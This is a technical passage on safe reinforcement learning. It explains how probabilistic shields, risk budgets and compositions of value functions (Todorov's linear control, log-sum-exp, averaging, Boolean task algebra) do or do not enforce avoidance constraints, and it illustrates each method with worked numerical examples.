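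The pessimistic shield makes the opposite assumption, that the policy would do the worst possible thing on every path the run did not take. It guarantees that every policy stays within the limit, but in the two rooms it blocks both bad doors. In experiments, Heck and colleagues found that it allowed the same actions as an absolute shield, so accepting some risk gave the policy no extra freedom.

Heck and colleagues compromise by choosing which risks to allow. A shield for the two rooms can allow the bad door on the left and block it on the right. They call this shield saturated because allowing any other policy as well would break the limit. To approach a saturated shield in practice, they start with one that permits only the safest actions and go through recorded choices from a log one at a time. They add a choice only if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow still respects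 the limit. The result depends on the order, since allowing an unimportant risk early can prevent them from adding a useful one later.

The same procedure works during operation if the shield changes only between runs. Every run, including the first, then respects the limit. Changing the shield in the middle of a run breaks the guarantee. In the example with two rooms, the shield would add the left door when a run entered the left room and the right door when it entered the right room, so it would never block a policy that chooses the bad door in both. Heck and colleagues report that the shields built between runs allowed significantly more than the other safe shields they tested, although they can need many recorded choices.

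### A policy that budgets its own risk

The impossibility result applies to a shield that receives the policy's current choice and the history. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids the problem by requiring the policy to plan its risk in advance. The method adds a safety level q to each state. This is the highest probability of failure the policy may still incur from there, and it starts at the overall limit p.

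At each step, the policy chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and assigns a safety level q′(s′) to every state that could come next. The shield imposes two conditions:

Σ P(s′ | s, π) q′(s′) ≤ q

q′(s′) ≥ β(s′), for every next state s′

P(s′ | s, π) is the probability of reaching s′ under the chosen mixture, and β(s′) is an upper bound on the least probability of eventual failure from s′. The first condition prevents the policy from allocating more risk than it has available. The second prevents it from setting a risk level that no behaviour could achieve.

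In the two rooms, the policy starts with q = 0.5. It can give the left room a level of 1 and the right room a level of 0, or the reverse, but not 1 to both. If it chooses the first option and the coin sends it right, it has to use the safe door. The policy makes this choice before the toss, so the question that a shield could not resolve from one run no longer arises. At the fork with a limit of 2% per trip, the best policy within the limit still takes the short route on 40% of trips. A shield that checks single actions against ε = 0.02 would block the short route completely.

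The first condition means that the expected safety level never rises from one step to the next. The second gives every failure state a level of 1, because β is 1 there. A failure probability above p would therefore raise the expected level above p. Since that level starts at p and never rises, the probability of ever entering a failure state is at most p. This guarantee holds for every policy that chooses according to the current state and safety level, trained or untrained, so it applies during both training and deployment. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, if β is exact, the best policy in the enlarged problem is the best of all policies that respect the limit.

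The proof assumes a finite MDP whose safety-relevant probabilities the designers know, and a bound β that is never below the true risk. Value iteration approaches the true risk from below, so stopping it early would make β too low. The researchers instead use interval iteration, which also gives an upper limit. The least risk at the starting state must also not exceed p. Because the bound covers an infinite run, an environment where every action always carries some risk fails this condition. Fixing the mission length and adding a step counter to the state would avoid the problem.

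The researchers tested the method in six simulated environments with limits between 0.1% and 5%. In one, a robot crossed a bridge over lava in a 20-by-20 grid, and each move had a 4% chance of going in a random direction. Another was a version of *Pac-Man* with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states and a limit of 1%. The shielded learner stayed within the limit during and after training in every environment. In the four grid worlds with a target to reach, it earned a reward at or near the maximum of 1. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded learner, and much more slowly on the bridge, where the safe path is harder to find. Two standard methods for expected-cost budgets also learned to respect the constraint, but neither earned a good reward in every environment.

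Of the remedies described so far, this one comes closest to enforcing a hard constraint without giving up performance. But it makes the learning problem larger, because the policy has to choose safety levels as well as actions.

### Risk budgets without a model

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the lowest achievable risk has to be estimated from experience. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) extends the idea to this case. It replaces the probability of failure with an expected discounted cost and gives each state a risk budget, the cost the policy may still expect to incur. A neural network, the backup critic, learns to estimate the lowest achievable cost of each action.

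The shield changes the policy's probabilities rather than blocking single actions. If the policy's plan would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost until the plan fits. For example, suppose a fall at the fork costs 1, the budget is 0.02 and the policy always chooses the short route. Ignoring discounting, the plan costs 0.05, so the shield gives the long route a weight of (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.05 = 0.6. The robot takes the short route on the remaining 40% of trips, the same share as with a known model. But if the critic estimated the cost of the short route at 0.01, the shield would let the robot take it every time.

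The paper's guarantee includes this weakness explicitly. If Δ is the critic's largest error and γ the discount factor for costs, a policy that starts with a sufficient budget x₀ satisfies

expected cost ≤ x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

The bound applies during training and in deployment, but it loosens as the critic's error grows. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the bound. The critic is likely to be least accurate early in training, when a learner most needs protection. The researchers expect the error to shrink with training and suggest starting with a smaller budget to compensate. Their proof that the shield preserves the best achievable reward covers only deterministic environments.

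The ProSh experiments covered six simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each and cost limits of 10 in four tasks and 5 in the other two. In the two tasks with a speed limit, ProSh stayed below the cost limit throughout training. In the two that required circling inside a boundary, it stayed below the limit after a few early steps. In the two tasks with hazards on the way to a goal, its average cost was below the limit, but the variation between runs extended above the limit in at least one task. Only one competing method was consistently safe in these two tasks, and it earned almost no reward.

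These are good results for a method that needs no model, but the guarantee covers only discounted expected cost, which is not a hard constraint on its own. The bound also contains an error term that nobody can measure exactly without knowing the environment.

The term "probabilistic shield" is also used for shields that handle uncertainty about the current state, whereas the thresholds and budgets above handle uncertainty about what happens next. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes a shield of this kind, which combines the original policy with noisy sensor readings to produce a safer policy. It uses a logic program to estimate how likely each action is to be safe. The calculation is differentiable, so a learner can train through the shield.

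## How is avoidance built into a combined value function?

A combined value function has no check like a shield's, so avoidance has to come from the values themselves. Suppose a robot has learned one value function for delivering parcels and another for staying away from stairs. Composition would combine them into a policy for "deliver parcels and stay away from the stairs" without new training. This is difficult because the value of doing two things at once is usually not a simple function of the values of doing each. Researchers therefore look for special cases in which simple arithmetic gives the right answer, and for close approximations.

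The main exact case comes from Emanuel Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009).

### A control problem with a linear equation

Todorov's problems have states, as an MDP does, but no list of actions. Left alone, the system moves from state x to state x′ with probability p(x′ | x). These are its passive dynamics. A controller can replace them with any other probabilities u(x′ | x), as long as it does not use a transition that the passive dynamics rule out. At each step it pays

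cost = q(x) + KL( u ‖ p )

KL( u ‖ p ) = Σ u(x′ | x) log( u(x′ | x) / p(x′ | x) ), summed over all next states x′

The running cost q(x) is the cost of being in state x. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the controller pushes the system from its natural behaviour, and is zero when the controller does nothing. A run ends when the system reaches a boundary state x, which adds a final cost f(x).

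Let v(x) be the optimal cost-to-go, the lowest expected total cost from x onwards. It satisfies

v(x) = q(x) + minᵤ [ KL( u ‖ p ) + Σ u(x′ | x) v(x′) ]

The minimum makes this equation hard to solve. To remove it, Todorov works with the desirability function z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is close to 1 in good states and close to 0 in bad ones. The expression in square brackets then equals Σ u log( u / (p z) ), which is smallest when u is proportional to p times z:

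u*(x′ | x) = p(x′ | x) z(x′) / Σ p(y | x) z(y), summed over all next states y

With this choice, the bracket equals −log Σ p(x′ | x) z(x′). Putting that back and taking exponentials gives the linear Bellman equation:

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′ | x) z(x′)

The desirability of a state is now a fixed weighted sum of the desirabilities of the next states. On the boundary, z(x) = exp(−f(x)).

Any weighted sum of solutions to a linear equation is also a solution. Take two tasks with the same passive dynamics, running cost and boundary states, but different final costs f₁ and f₂. If z₁ and z₂ solve them, then z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ solves a third task exactly, in every state. The final cost of that task is

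f(x) = −log( w₁ exp(−f₁(x)) + w₂ exp(−f₂(x)) )

The conditions are necessary because tasks with different running costs or dynamics satisfy different linear equations, and a sum of their solutions generally satisfies neither. Todorov also shows that the optimal controller for the new task is a blend of the old ones, where controller k's weight in state x is proportional to wₖzₖ(x). Each controller therefore has more influence in states that are good for its own task.

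For example, a cart stands on a slope between two doors. Without control, it rolls through the left door 80% of the time and through the right door 20% of the time. The first task has a final cost of 0 at the left door and 5 at the right, and the second task has the reverse. Neither task has a running cost. The cart's desirability is 0.8 + 0.2e⁻⁵ = 0.801 for the first task and 0.8e⁻⁵ + 0.2 = 0.205 for the second. The first task's controller sends the cart through the left door 99.8% of the time, and the second task's controller does so 2.6% of the time.

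With equal weights, the blend in the starting state is 79.6% of the first controller and 20.4% of the second, which sends the cart left 80% of the time. This is the passive behaviour, and it is optimal because both doors have a cost of 0.69 in the combined task, so steering has no benefit.

### Why a weighted sum means "or"

The combined final cost is a smoothed minimum of the component tasks' final costs. A boundary state has a low combined cost if at least one component task gives it a low cost, so the combined task is, for example, to reach either the left door or the right door. Todorov shows the same effect in a preliminary model of a human arm with about 20 million discrete states. He mixed the controllers for two distant targets, and the mixed controller moved the hand to one target or the other, depending on where the hand started. If something pushed the hand on the way, the controller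 could switch targets.

Combining tasks with "or" does not enforce avoidance. Suppose a pit is a boundary state that costs 3 in a delivery task, because the parcel arrives late, and 100 in an avoidance task. With equal weights, the combined cost of the pit is −log( ½e⁻³ + ½e⁻¹⁰⁰ ) = 3.69. The penalty of 100 has almost no effect because a policy that delivers the parcel by way of the pit satisfies "deliver the parcel or avoid the pit".

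In Todorov's framework, avoidance has to be part of what all the tasks share. If every component task has a cost of 100 at the pit, so does any mixture whose weights add up to 1. A high running cost near the pit also carries over if every task includes it. The engineer therefore has to decide what is dangerous before solving any of the tasks, and cannot add or remove a danger later.

The framework also lets the controller change the probability of any transition, including accidents. If the passive dynamics of the short route at the fork included a 5% chance of a fall, the controller could remove that chance for a KL penalty of −log 0.95, or about 0.05. A real robot cannot control whether a loose stone stays in place. The linear equation therefore holds in a random environment only if the controller can influence the randomness.

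### An exact "or" for soft value functions

Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, carried Todorov's result over to ordinary actions and soft value functions. An entropy bonus is the same as a KL penalty for departing from a uniformly random policy, up to a constant, so exp(Q/α) can play the part of the desirability function. With non-negative weights that add up to 1, the combined function is

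Q(s, a) = α log( w₁ exp(Q₁(s, a)/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂(s, a)/α) )

Researchers call this rule log-sum-exp. As the temperature α approaches zero, the weights lose their influence and the result approaches the larger of the two values.

The theorem assumes that the tasks share their states, actions and terminal states, and that their rewards differ only in the terminal states. It also assumes deterministic transitions, as the conference version, *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), states in its abstract. With random transitions, Q contains the average of the next state's value, and the exponential of an average is not the average of the exponentials. If an action leads with equal chance to a state of value 0 or one of value −10, the exponential of the average is e⁻⁵ = 0.007, while the average of the exponentials is about 0.5. The equation for exp(Q/α) is then no longer linear,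 so weighted sums stop being solutions.

Few other cases have an exact formula. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a new proof of the theorem under the same assumptions, and notes that no formula for combining values is exact in general when rewards are combined in an arbitrary way. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) derives upper and lower bounds instead of exact values for random transitions and general rewards.

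Van Niekerk and colleagues tested composition in a small video game with six objects, a square and a circle in each of blue, beige and purple. The reward was -0.1 for each step and 1 for collecting the right object. They trained neural networks on separate tasks, such as "collect a purple object", using images of the screen. With the combined value function for "purple or blue", the player went to the nearest object of either colour without further training.

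For "blue and square", the researchers averaged the two value functions. The resulting policy was a good approximation but behaved suboptimally near beige squares, because averaging assigns some value to objects that meet only one condition.

### Averaging as an approximate "and"

Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, had proposed this averaging rule for robots. They argue that "and" is more useful than "or" in robotics, because a robot usually has to reach its target and avoid the obstacle. They define the combined reward as the average of the component rewards and approximate its value function by the average of the component value functions:

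Q(s, a) ≈ ½ ( Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) )

The resulting policy is proportional to the square root of the product of the two component policies, so an action remains likely only if both assign it a reasonable probability.

The approximation errs on the optimistic side. Suppose a robot can cross a yard or walk around it. The yard has a near exit beside a pit, which carries a penalty of 10 in the avoidance task, and a safe far exit, which carries a penalty of 10 for extra walking. The delivery value function gives the yard a value of 0, based on the near exit, and the avoidance value function also gives it 0, based on the far exit. Any real crossing has a combined penalty of 10, so walking around would be better, with a penalty of 8. But the average of the two value functions is 0, which makes crossing look better.

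Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018) call this rule compositional optimism in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*. The overestimate depends on how much the component policies disagree in future states, and Haarnoja and colleagues use the same disagreement to bound the reward the combined policy can lose. Hunt and colleagues learn the overestimate as a separate function and subtract it from the average, which in principle gives the exact value for the combined task. However, the correction has to cover every weighting of the two tasks, and it becomes much harder to estimate with more than two tasks.

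### Stacking blocks around an obstacle

Haarnoja and colleagues first tested averaging on a simulated planar robot arm that pushed a cylinder. Some policies learned to push it to a given horizontal position, and another to a given vertical position. Merging one of each produced a policy for pushing the cylinder to a point on the table. With soft Q-learning, the merged policies left the cylinder an average of 0.09 to 0.15 from the three target points, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for policies trained directly on those points. Merging required no new experience in the simulator.

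The second test used a seven-joint Sawyer robot arm. The arm learned to push one Lego block onto another in less than two hours, and the final policy succeeded in all 20 trials with no obstacles on the table. The researchers then placed a tower of Lego blocks in the way and trained a separate avoidance policy. Its reward encouraged avoiding the tower and moving towards the target block, but left out the terms that teach precise stacking.

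Each policy ran ten times with the tower in place. The stacking policy hit the tower every time but still stacked the blocks in three of the ten runs. The avoidance policy brought the block close to its target but never stacked it. The combined policy avoided the tower and stacked the blocks in all ten runs.

The experiment shows that averaging can work on a physical robot with learned, imperfect value functions, but it is weak evidence that averaging can enforce a hard constraint. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 26% at the 95% confidence level. The obstacle also stood in a fixed place, and the avoidance policy had already learned to approach the target block. The two policies were therefore similar for much of the movement, and averaging is most accurate when policies are similar.

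### The fork under three rules

The fork example shows how these rules differ. For the delivery task, the short route has a value of −1 and the long route −3. A second value function, the avoidance term, applies a penalty of 100 for a fall. The short route has a 5% risk of falling, so its avoidance value is −5, while the long route's is 0. The temperature is 1.

| Rule | Short route | Long route | Trips on the short route | Trips with a fall |
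|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery task alone | −1 | −3 | 88% | 4.4% |
| Sum | −6 | −3 | 4.7% | 0.24% |
| Average | −3 | −1.5 | 18% | 0.9% |
| Log-sum-exp, equal weights | −1.7 | −0.6 | 26% | 1.3% |

The sum gives the same policy as training from the start with the penalty in the reward. The sum is exact here because the robot makes only one decision, so there are no later choices where the component policies could differ.

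Averaging the two value functions instead of summing them makes the policy take the short route almost four times as often. Averaging halves every value, so the gap between the routes shrinks from 3 to 1.5 while the temperature stays at 1. The policy depends on the gap divided by the temperature, so averaging has the same effect as summing and doubling the temperature. To get the same policy as summing, the designer would have to halve the temperature or raise the penalty from 100 to 160.

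The effect grows with the number of skills. Suppose the robot also has a value function for recharging its battery that gives both routes the same value. Adding it to the sum doesn't change the gap between the routes, but including it in the average reduces the gap to 1, and the robot takes the short route on 27% of trips. With a temperature near zero, the problem disappears, because the sum and the average rank the actions in the same order.

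With log-sum-exp, even an infinite penalty would leave the robot on the short route on 26% of trips, because the delivery task alone gives that route enough value for the policy to keep choosing it sometimes. The exactness theorem doesn't apply here either, since the fall is random.

All three rules stay below the owner's limit of 2% of trips, but none of them contains that limit. They meet it only because the penalty, rewards and temperature happen to produce these numbers. *COP-Q* (2026), a paper on robot control, observes that adding a safety value to a reward value does not by itself give safety priority, and it introduces the priority separately.

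A weight λ on the avoidance term gives the designer some control. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) proves that if a policy is soft-optimal for the reward value plus λ times a safety value, its expected safety never falls as λ rises. In the proof, both value functions describe the combined policy itself, so the result does not automatically carry over to separately trained functions, which describe the policies they came from.

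*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) builds in avoidance by replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty for departing from a behaviour policy that stays within safe states. Ordinary soft Q-learning is the special case in which the behaviour policy is uniformly random. At the fork, a behaviour policy that never took the short route would rule it out completely, as a shield does. If the behaviour policy took it 1% of the time, the delivery values alone would raise that to 7%. The method still requires a behaviour policy that is known to be safe.

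### From not stopping to not entering

Another line of work replaces numerical penalties with logic. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, treat a task as a set of goal states and combine tasks with "and", "or" and "not". Their value functions take the goal g as an additional input, so that Q(s, g, a) is the value of taking action a in state s on the way to g. Without it, a value function for "blue" would hold information only about the nearest blue object, and combining it with one for "square" could miss a blue square further away. The rules are:

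Q₁ and Q₂ = min( Q₁, Q₂ )

Q₁ or Q₂ = max( Q₁, Q₂ )

not Q = Q_max + Q_min − Q

Q_max is the value function for a task in which every goal has the highest possible reward, and Q_min is the value function for a task in which every goal has the lowest. Taking the minimum of the tasks' value functions, unlike averaging them, gives no partial credit to a state that satisfies only one of the tasks. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the composition rules are exact when transitions are deterministic and the tasks differ only in their terminal rewards. They also report that the resulting policies were still optimal or nearly so in experiments that violated these assumptions.

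In this algebra, "not" restricts only where a run ends. In their grid world, a run ends only when the player chooses to stay on a goal, so "not purple" means that the player does not stop at a purple object, but it can still walk over one. *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2024) gives the example of a rubbish lorry that must keep out of residential areas while it carries hazardous waste. Under the earlier rules, the lorry would not end its trip in a residential area but could drive through one. Permanently forbidding these areas would not work, because the lorry also has to collect rubbish there.

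Leahy and colleagues add penalties for passing through a region and arrange them in levels. Each level is η times as severe as the one below, where the multiplier η is at least as large as the number of steps in the longest detour the system might need. With η = 50 and a cost of 0.1 per step, the penalties are:

- 5 for each step in a region that is not the goal;
- 250 for each step in a region that the task forbids, or for stopping in a region that does not satisfy the task;
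- 12,500 for the worst kind of wrong stop.

A detour of 49 steps adds up to a penalty of 4.9, which is less than the penalty for one step through an unwanted region, so the best policy always takes the detour. Nobody knows η in advance, so the paper suggests estimating it or choosing a very large number, though larger penalties slow learning.

The penalties support two meanings of "avoid". Under the weaker one, minimum violation, the system treats all unwanted regions alike and crosses as few as possible. This works with the simple formula for "not". The stronger one, prioritised safety, uses the penalty of 250 to keep the system out of the specific regions the task forbids. It needs a separately trained value function for each negated task, such as "not residential".

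In a grid world built to compare the methods, the goal was in regions A and B, and regions C and D were forbidden. Where every route to the goal crossed some other region, the minimum-violation policy went through the forbidden region D. Prioritised safety with separate functions for "not C" and "not D" sometimes moved back and forth forever because the two functions led towards different routes, a behaviour called chattering. A single function trained for "not C and not D" solved the task by going through E, a permitted region. The proof for prioritised safety therefore allows only one negated function at a time, unless the system stores extra routes for a known number of regions.

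The researchers demonstrated the method in the grid world, the image-based object-collecting game, and a physics simulation of a robot with laser sensors. The penalties made training harder, and in the game the network first learned to reach objects without penalties and then learned to avoid the unwanted ones. With the combined policies, agents walked around unwanted objects that they went straight through with the earlier method. The demonstrations show individual routes, and the researchers chose the best policies from four training runs, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the method fails.

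The proofs again assume a deterministic MDP, and here the assumption matters for safety as well as accuracy. If an action is certain to lead to the forbidden region, a penalty larger than the reward lost by any detour is enough. If the action only might lead there, the penalty must exceed the reward lost by the detour divided by the probability of failure. This threshold is 40 at the fork, and it would be 20,000 if the risk of a fall were one in 10,000. Choosing the penalty therefore requires an estimate of the smallest risk that matters.

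## Does a constraint that holds for each part hold for the combined policy?

With an infinite penalty on failure, an engineer would not need to estimate the smallest risk that matters, because avoiding any chance of failure would justify any detour. The engineer could train one policy that never enters a pit, train others for the tasks and combine them. But the combined policy avoids the pit only if the composition rule preserves the infinite penalty, which some rules do not. The rules also differ in how they treat components that are nearly but not perfectly safe.

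### Zeros in a weighted sum

In Todorov's framework, giving the pit an infinite final cost makes its desirability exp(−∞) = 0. The optimal controller for a single such task weights each next state by its desirability, so it never enters the pit.

For two tasks, the combined desirability of the pit is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂. Neither term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both components assign the pit zero desirability. If one component assigns it zero and the other gives it a finite cost f, the combined policy can enter the pit at a cost of f − log w, where w is the second component's weight. Halving w adds only 0.69 to the cost, and raising the cost from 3 to 100 this way would require a weight of e⁻⁹⁷.

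Suppose the cart on the slope can also roll into a pit. Without control, it reaches the left door 70% of the time, the right door 20% and the pit 10%. The left-door task has a cost of 0 at the left door, 5 at the right door and infinity at the pit. The right-door task has a cost of 5 at the left door, 0 at the right door and only 3 at the pit, because its designer treated a fall as a delay. The left-door controller never enters the pit, while the right-door controller enters it in 2.4% of runs. With equal weights, the combined controller enters it in 0.55% of runs.

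This figure follows from a formula for the probability of a whole path, which Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) give in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*:

p*(path) = p(path) · exp( −total state cost of the path ) / z(x₀)

Here p(path) is the probability of the path without control, the state cost includes the final cost, and x₀ is the starting state. Inserting the combined final cost splits the formula into two parts:

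p*(path) = m₁ p₁*(path) + m₂ p₂*(path)

The factor mₖ is controller k's weight in the blend at the starting state. The combined controller therefore produces the same distribution of paths as picking one component at random with these weights and following it to the end. Its failure probability is the weighted average of the components' failure probabilities, which in the example is 0.77 × 0 + 0.23 × 2.4%. So if every component fails on at most 1% of runs, the combination does too, whatever the positive weights.

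The engineer does not always have to know every danger before solving the tasks. Todorov allows components with negative values as long as the combined desirability stays positive. The engineer can therefore solve one more linear problem, with a desirability of 1 at the pit and 0 at both doors, and subtract e⁻³ times its solution from the right-door task. The result is exactly the right-door task with an infinite cost at the pit. The subtraction must be precise. If it removes only 99% of the pit's desirability, the cost there is 7.6 instead of infinity, and the cart still enters the pit on 0.024% of runs.

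Accuracy is hardest to achieve near the boundary. Todorov approximated the solutions of a problem with 24,520 interior states by combining 70 or 40 components. The desirability z was accurate almost everywhere, but near the boundary it was negative in places, where the cost −log z is undefined. He suggests using more components, or components that are always positive.

### Noise that the controller can change

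These results assume that the controller can alter the randomness of the environment. As Dvijotham and Todorov put it, anything the controller can accomplish could also happen by chance, and vice versa. Even eliminating an accident that has a 99% probability adds a KL penalty of only 4.6. In the continuous-time version, noise and control act in the same directions, and the penalty on control is divided by the variance of the noise, so doubling the noise's standard deviation cuts the penalty to a quarter.

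Under this assumption, even an infinite penalty doesn't protect the robot at the fork. Suppose a fall costs infinity and the passive dynamics choose each route half the time. The short route has a desirability of 0.95 × e⁻¹ = 0.349, and the long route has e⁻³ = 0.050. In the model, the optimal controller takes the short route on 87.5% of trips and never falls, because it sets the probability of a slip to zero. A real robot cannot prevent slips, so with the same route probabilities it falls on 4.4% of trips, about as often as with no penalty.

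An ordinary Q-function handles the same fall correctly because it averages the costs themselves over slips that the robot cannot control. The value of the short route includes 0.05 × (−∞), so it is minus infinity and the robot never takes the route. Todorov's equation instead averages exponentials, and an infinite cost contributes only a zero to that average.

### The push near a wall

Many robots move continuously, and their constraints are often walls rather than single states. Consider a drone that moves along a line with a wall at x = 0 and a target at x = L. Its position changes by

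dx = u dt + σ dω

where u is the control velocity, dω is random noise and σ is the size of the noise. With no running cost, an infinite cost at the wall and none at the target, the desirability is z(x) = x/L. Todorov's formula for the optimal control then gives

u*(x) = σ² z′(x) / z(x) = σ² / x

The desirability x/L is also the probability that an uncontrolled drone drifts to the target before it hits the wall. The control makes the drone move exactly like an uncontrolled drone that happens to miss the wall. This is an example of Doob's transform, which turns a random process into the same process conditioned on an event, in this case never touching the wall.

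The control grows without limit as the drone approaches the wall. If σ is 0.5 metres per square root of a second, the control is 0.25 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre, 2.5 at 10 centimetres and 25 at 1 centimetre.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) shows why the push has to grow like this. A control barrier function is a function of the state that is positive inside a safe set. A controller keeps the system in that set by constraining the function's rate of change. An earlier theorem claimed that this keeps noisy systems safe with probability one, without needing unlimited control. The paper refutes the theorem with a particle that moves purely at random, which satisfies the theorem's condition but eventually crosses the boundary.

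They then prove that safety depends on how fast the ratio of drift to squared noise grows near the boundary. Let h be the distance to the boundary. If the ratio is γ/h with γ ≥ ½, the system never reaches the boundary. If the ratio grows more slowly than 1/h and the noise does not vanish, the system reaches the boundary with positive probability. The drone's control gives a ratio of 1/x, which is twice the minimum.

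Real motors have a top speed. If the drone's control cannot exceed 2.5 metres per second, the control stops growing when the drone is 10 centimetres from the wall. With this limit, a drone that starts 1 metre from the wall and flies for an unlimited time hits it with probability 2.4%. Doubling the top speed halves this probability, but no finite speed makes it zero.

Computers also update the control in steps. With 100 updates per second, the noise in one step has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. At 5 centimetres from the wall, the control is 5 metres per second, which moves the drone another 5 centimetres away on average. A gust of more than two standard deviations towards the wall still pushes the drone past it, and this has a probability of 2.3%. Faster updates don't reduce this worst case. With 10,000 updates per second, the same 2.3% applies at a distance of 5 millimetres, although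 the drone gets that close much less often. The discrete controller of Dvijotham and Todorov avoids the problem by cutting off the part of the probability distribution beyond the wall, whereas a motor can only shift the average. The two controllers agree only as the time step approaches zero.

Composition weakens the push even if the motors are perfect. Each controller's weight in the mixture is proportional to its desirability. Near the wall, the careful controller's push grows like 1/x, but its weight shrinks in proportion to x, so its contribution stays finite. Suppose L is 1 metre and the other task has no cost at the wall, so its desirability is 1 everywhere. With equal weights, the combined control is σ²/(1 + x), or 0.25 metres per second at the wall. A drone that starts halfway to the target hits the wall one time in three.

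A probability of staying safe is therefore a more realistic goal than certainty for such systems. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) proposes a barrier function that gives this probability.

### Infinite penalties in sums and averages

A combined Q-function can keep an infinite penalty even if only one component has it. A sum keeps the penalty because adding any finite number to minus infinity gives minus infinity, so the forbidden action gets a probability of zero. An average with positive weights also keeps it, as does the minimum, which the Boolean algebra uses for "and". Log-sum-exp and the maximum, which both express "or", keep the penalty only if every component has it.

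An infinite penalty in a sum also keeps the system safe for the whole run, much as a shield does. In each state of the winning region, the avoidance term gives at least one action a finite value, and every such action leads only to states in the winning region. A system that starts there therefore stays there, by the same induction that proves a shield's guarantee. The argument holds when the environment is random, because any chance of leaving the region makes the action's value minus infinity. It also holds when the sum is a poor estimate of the true combined value, as long as the task values are finite.

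Two avoidance terms can still fail when added together. Suppose a narrow corridor has a pit at its far end, and a heavy cart rolls in behind anyone who enters. The robot can avoid the pit by stopping or avoid the cart by moving on, but it can't do both. At the entrance, both terms are finite, since each is computed as if the robot will later act to avoid that one hazard. Their sum is therefore finite too, and the combined policy can enter. Inside the corridor, every action has a value of minus infinity, and the formula for the policy divides zero by zero.

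A state can lie in the winning region for each constraint separately but not in the winning region for both constraints together. Combining separately trained avoidance terms can therefore fail, and so can combining separately computed shields. The remedy is to train one avoidance term on all the failure states together and retrain it whenever the engineer adds a danger.

### Components that are nearly safe

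If the penalties are finite, every soft-optimal component gives the unsafe action some small probability. One might hope that the combined policy gives it no more than the largest of these probabilities.

Two policies can each satisfy a constraint while the policy obtained by averaging their value functions violates it. Suppose a car is heading for a tree. One policy steers left with probability 98%, right with probability 1% and straight ahead with probability 1%. The other has the same probabilities with left and right exchanged. Averaging their value functions gives a policy proportional to the square root of the product of their probabilities, which is 0.099 for left, 0.099 for right and 0.01 for straight ahead. The combined policy hits the tree 4.8% of the time. If each policy steers to the other's preferred side with a probability of only 0.01%, and still goes straight 1% of the time,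 the figure rises to 33%. This happens because each policy rarely steers to the other's preferred side, so the product of their probabilities is small for both left and right, which makes going straight relatively more likely. Summing the value functions gives almost the same result in this second case.

Log-sum-exp does keep the limit in each state, because the combined probability of an action is a weighted average of the component probabilities, but it can break a limit on the whole run. In the earlier example, a coin toss sends a robot into a left or right room, each with a safe door and a bad door that leads to failure. Suppose one policy values the bad door at 10 in the left room and −10 in the right room, and another policy has the reverse values. Both value the safe doors at 0, and the temperature is 1. Each policy fails on half of its runs. Log-sum-exp gives the bad door a high value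 in both rooms, so the combined policy fails on more than 99.9% of runs.

In Todorov's setting, the combined controller cannot break a constraint that every component satisfies, because its paths are a mixture of the components' paths. That result depends on each controller being able to influence the coin.

| Rule | Infinite penalty in only one component | Limit that every component meets | Slip that the robot cannot control |
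|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of desirability functions | Lost | Kept for the whole run | Treated as controllable, so the robot still falls |
| Log-sum-exp of Q-functions | Lost | Kept at each step, but not for the whole run | Blocked only if every component has the infinite penalty |
| Sum of Q-functions | Kept | Can be exceeded | Blocked, however unlikely the slip |
| Average of Q-functions | Kept | Can be exceeded | Blocked, however unlikely the slip |
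| Minimum of Q-functions | Kept | Can be exceeded | Blocked, however unlikely the slip |

### When a finite penalty is enough

Learning algorithms cannot work with infinite penalties, so engineers use large finite ones. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a large enough penalty can replace the constraint when there is no entropy bonus. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and a limit on the number of steps between leaving the winning region and failing.

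The proof compares values on the two sides of the boundary. A system that has left the winning region pays the penalty p within T steps. With a discount factor γ, this lowers the value of its state by at least pγᵀ. A large enough p therefore makes every state outside the region worse than every state inside it, and an optimal policy never leaves. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the theorem gives a sufficient penalty of

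p = 1 / ( γ (1 − γ) γᵀ )

For γ = 0.9, the penalty threshold is 32 when failure follows within 10 steps and about 418,000 when it can take 100 steps. For γ = 0.99, the threshold for 100 steps is only 276. A learner with a lower γ needs a much larger penalty because it discounts the failure more heavily. Raising the penalty further above the threshold does not change the optimal policies.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a system that, once it fails, stays in the failure state and is penalized at every step. It too assumes that an unsafe action leads to failure within a fixed number of steps.

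For random environments, *ROSARL* (2023) derives a finite "Minmax penalty", at which the optimal policy minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe terminal state. The penalty depends on how controllable the environment is, measured by the smallest difference between any two policies in the probability of reaching a safe goal. At the fork this difference is only 0.05, so the threshold is as high as 40. Even the minimum probability of failure may exceed a chosen limit, since in some environments the safest policy still fails often.

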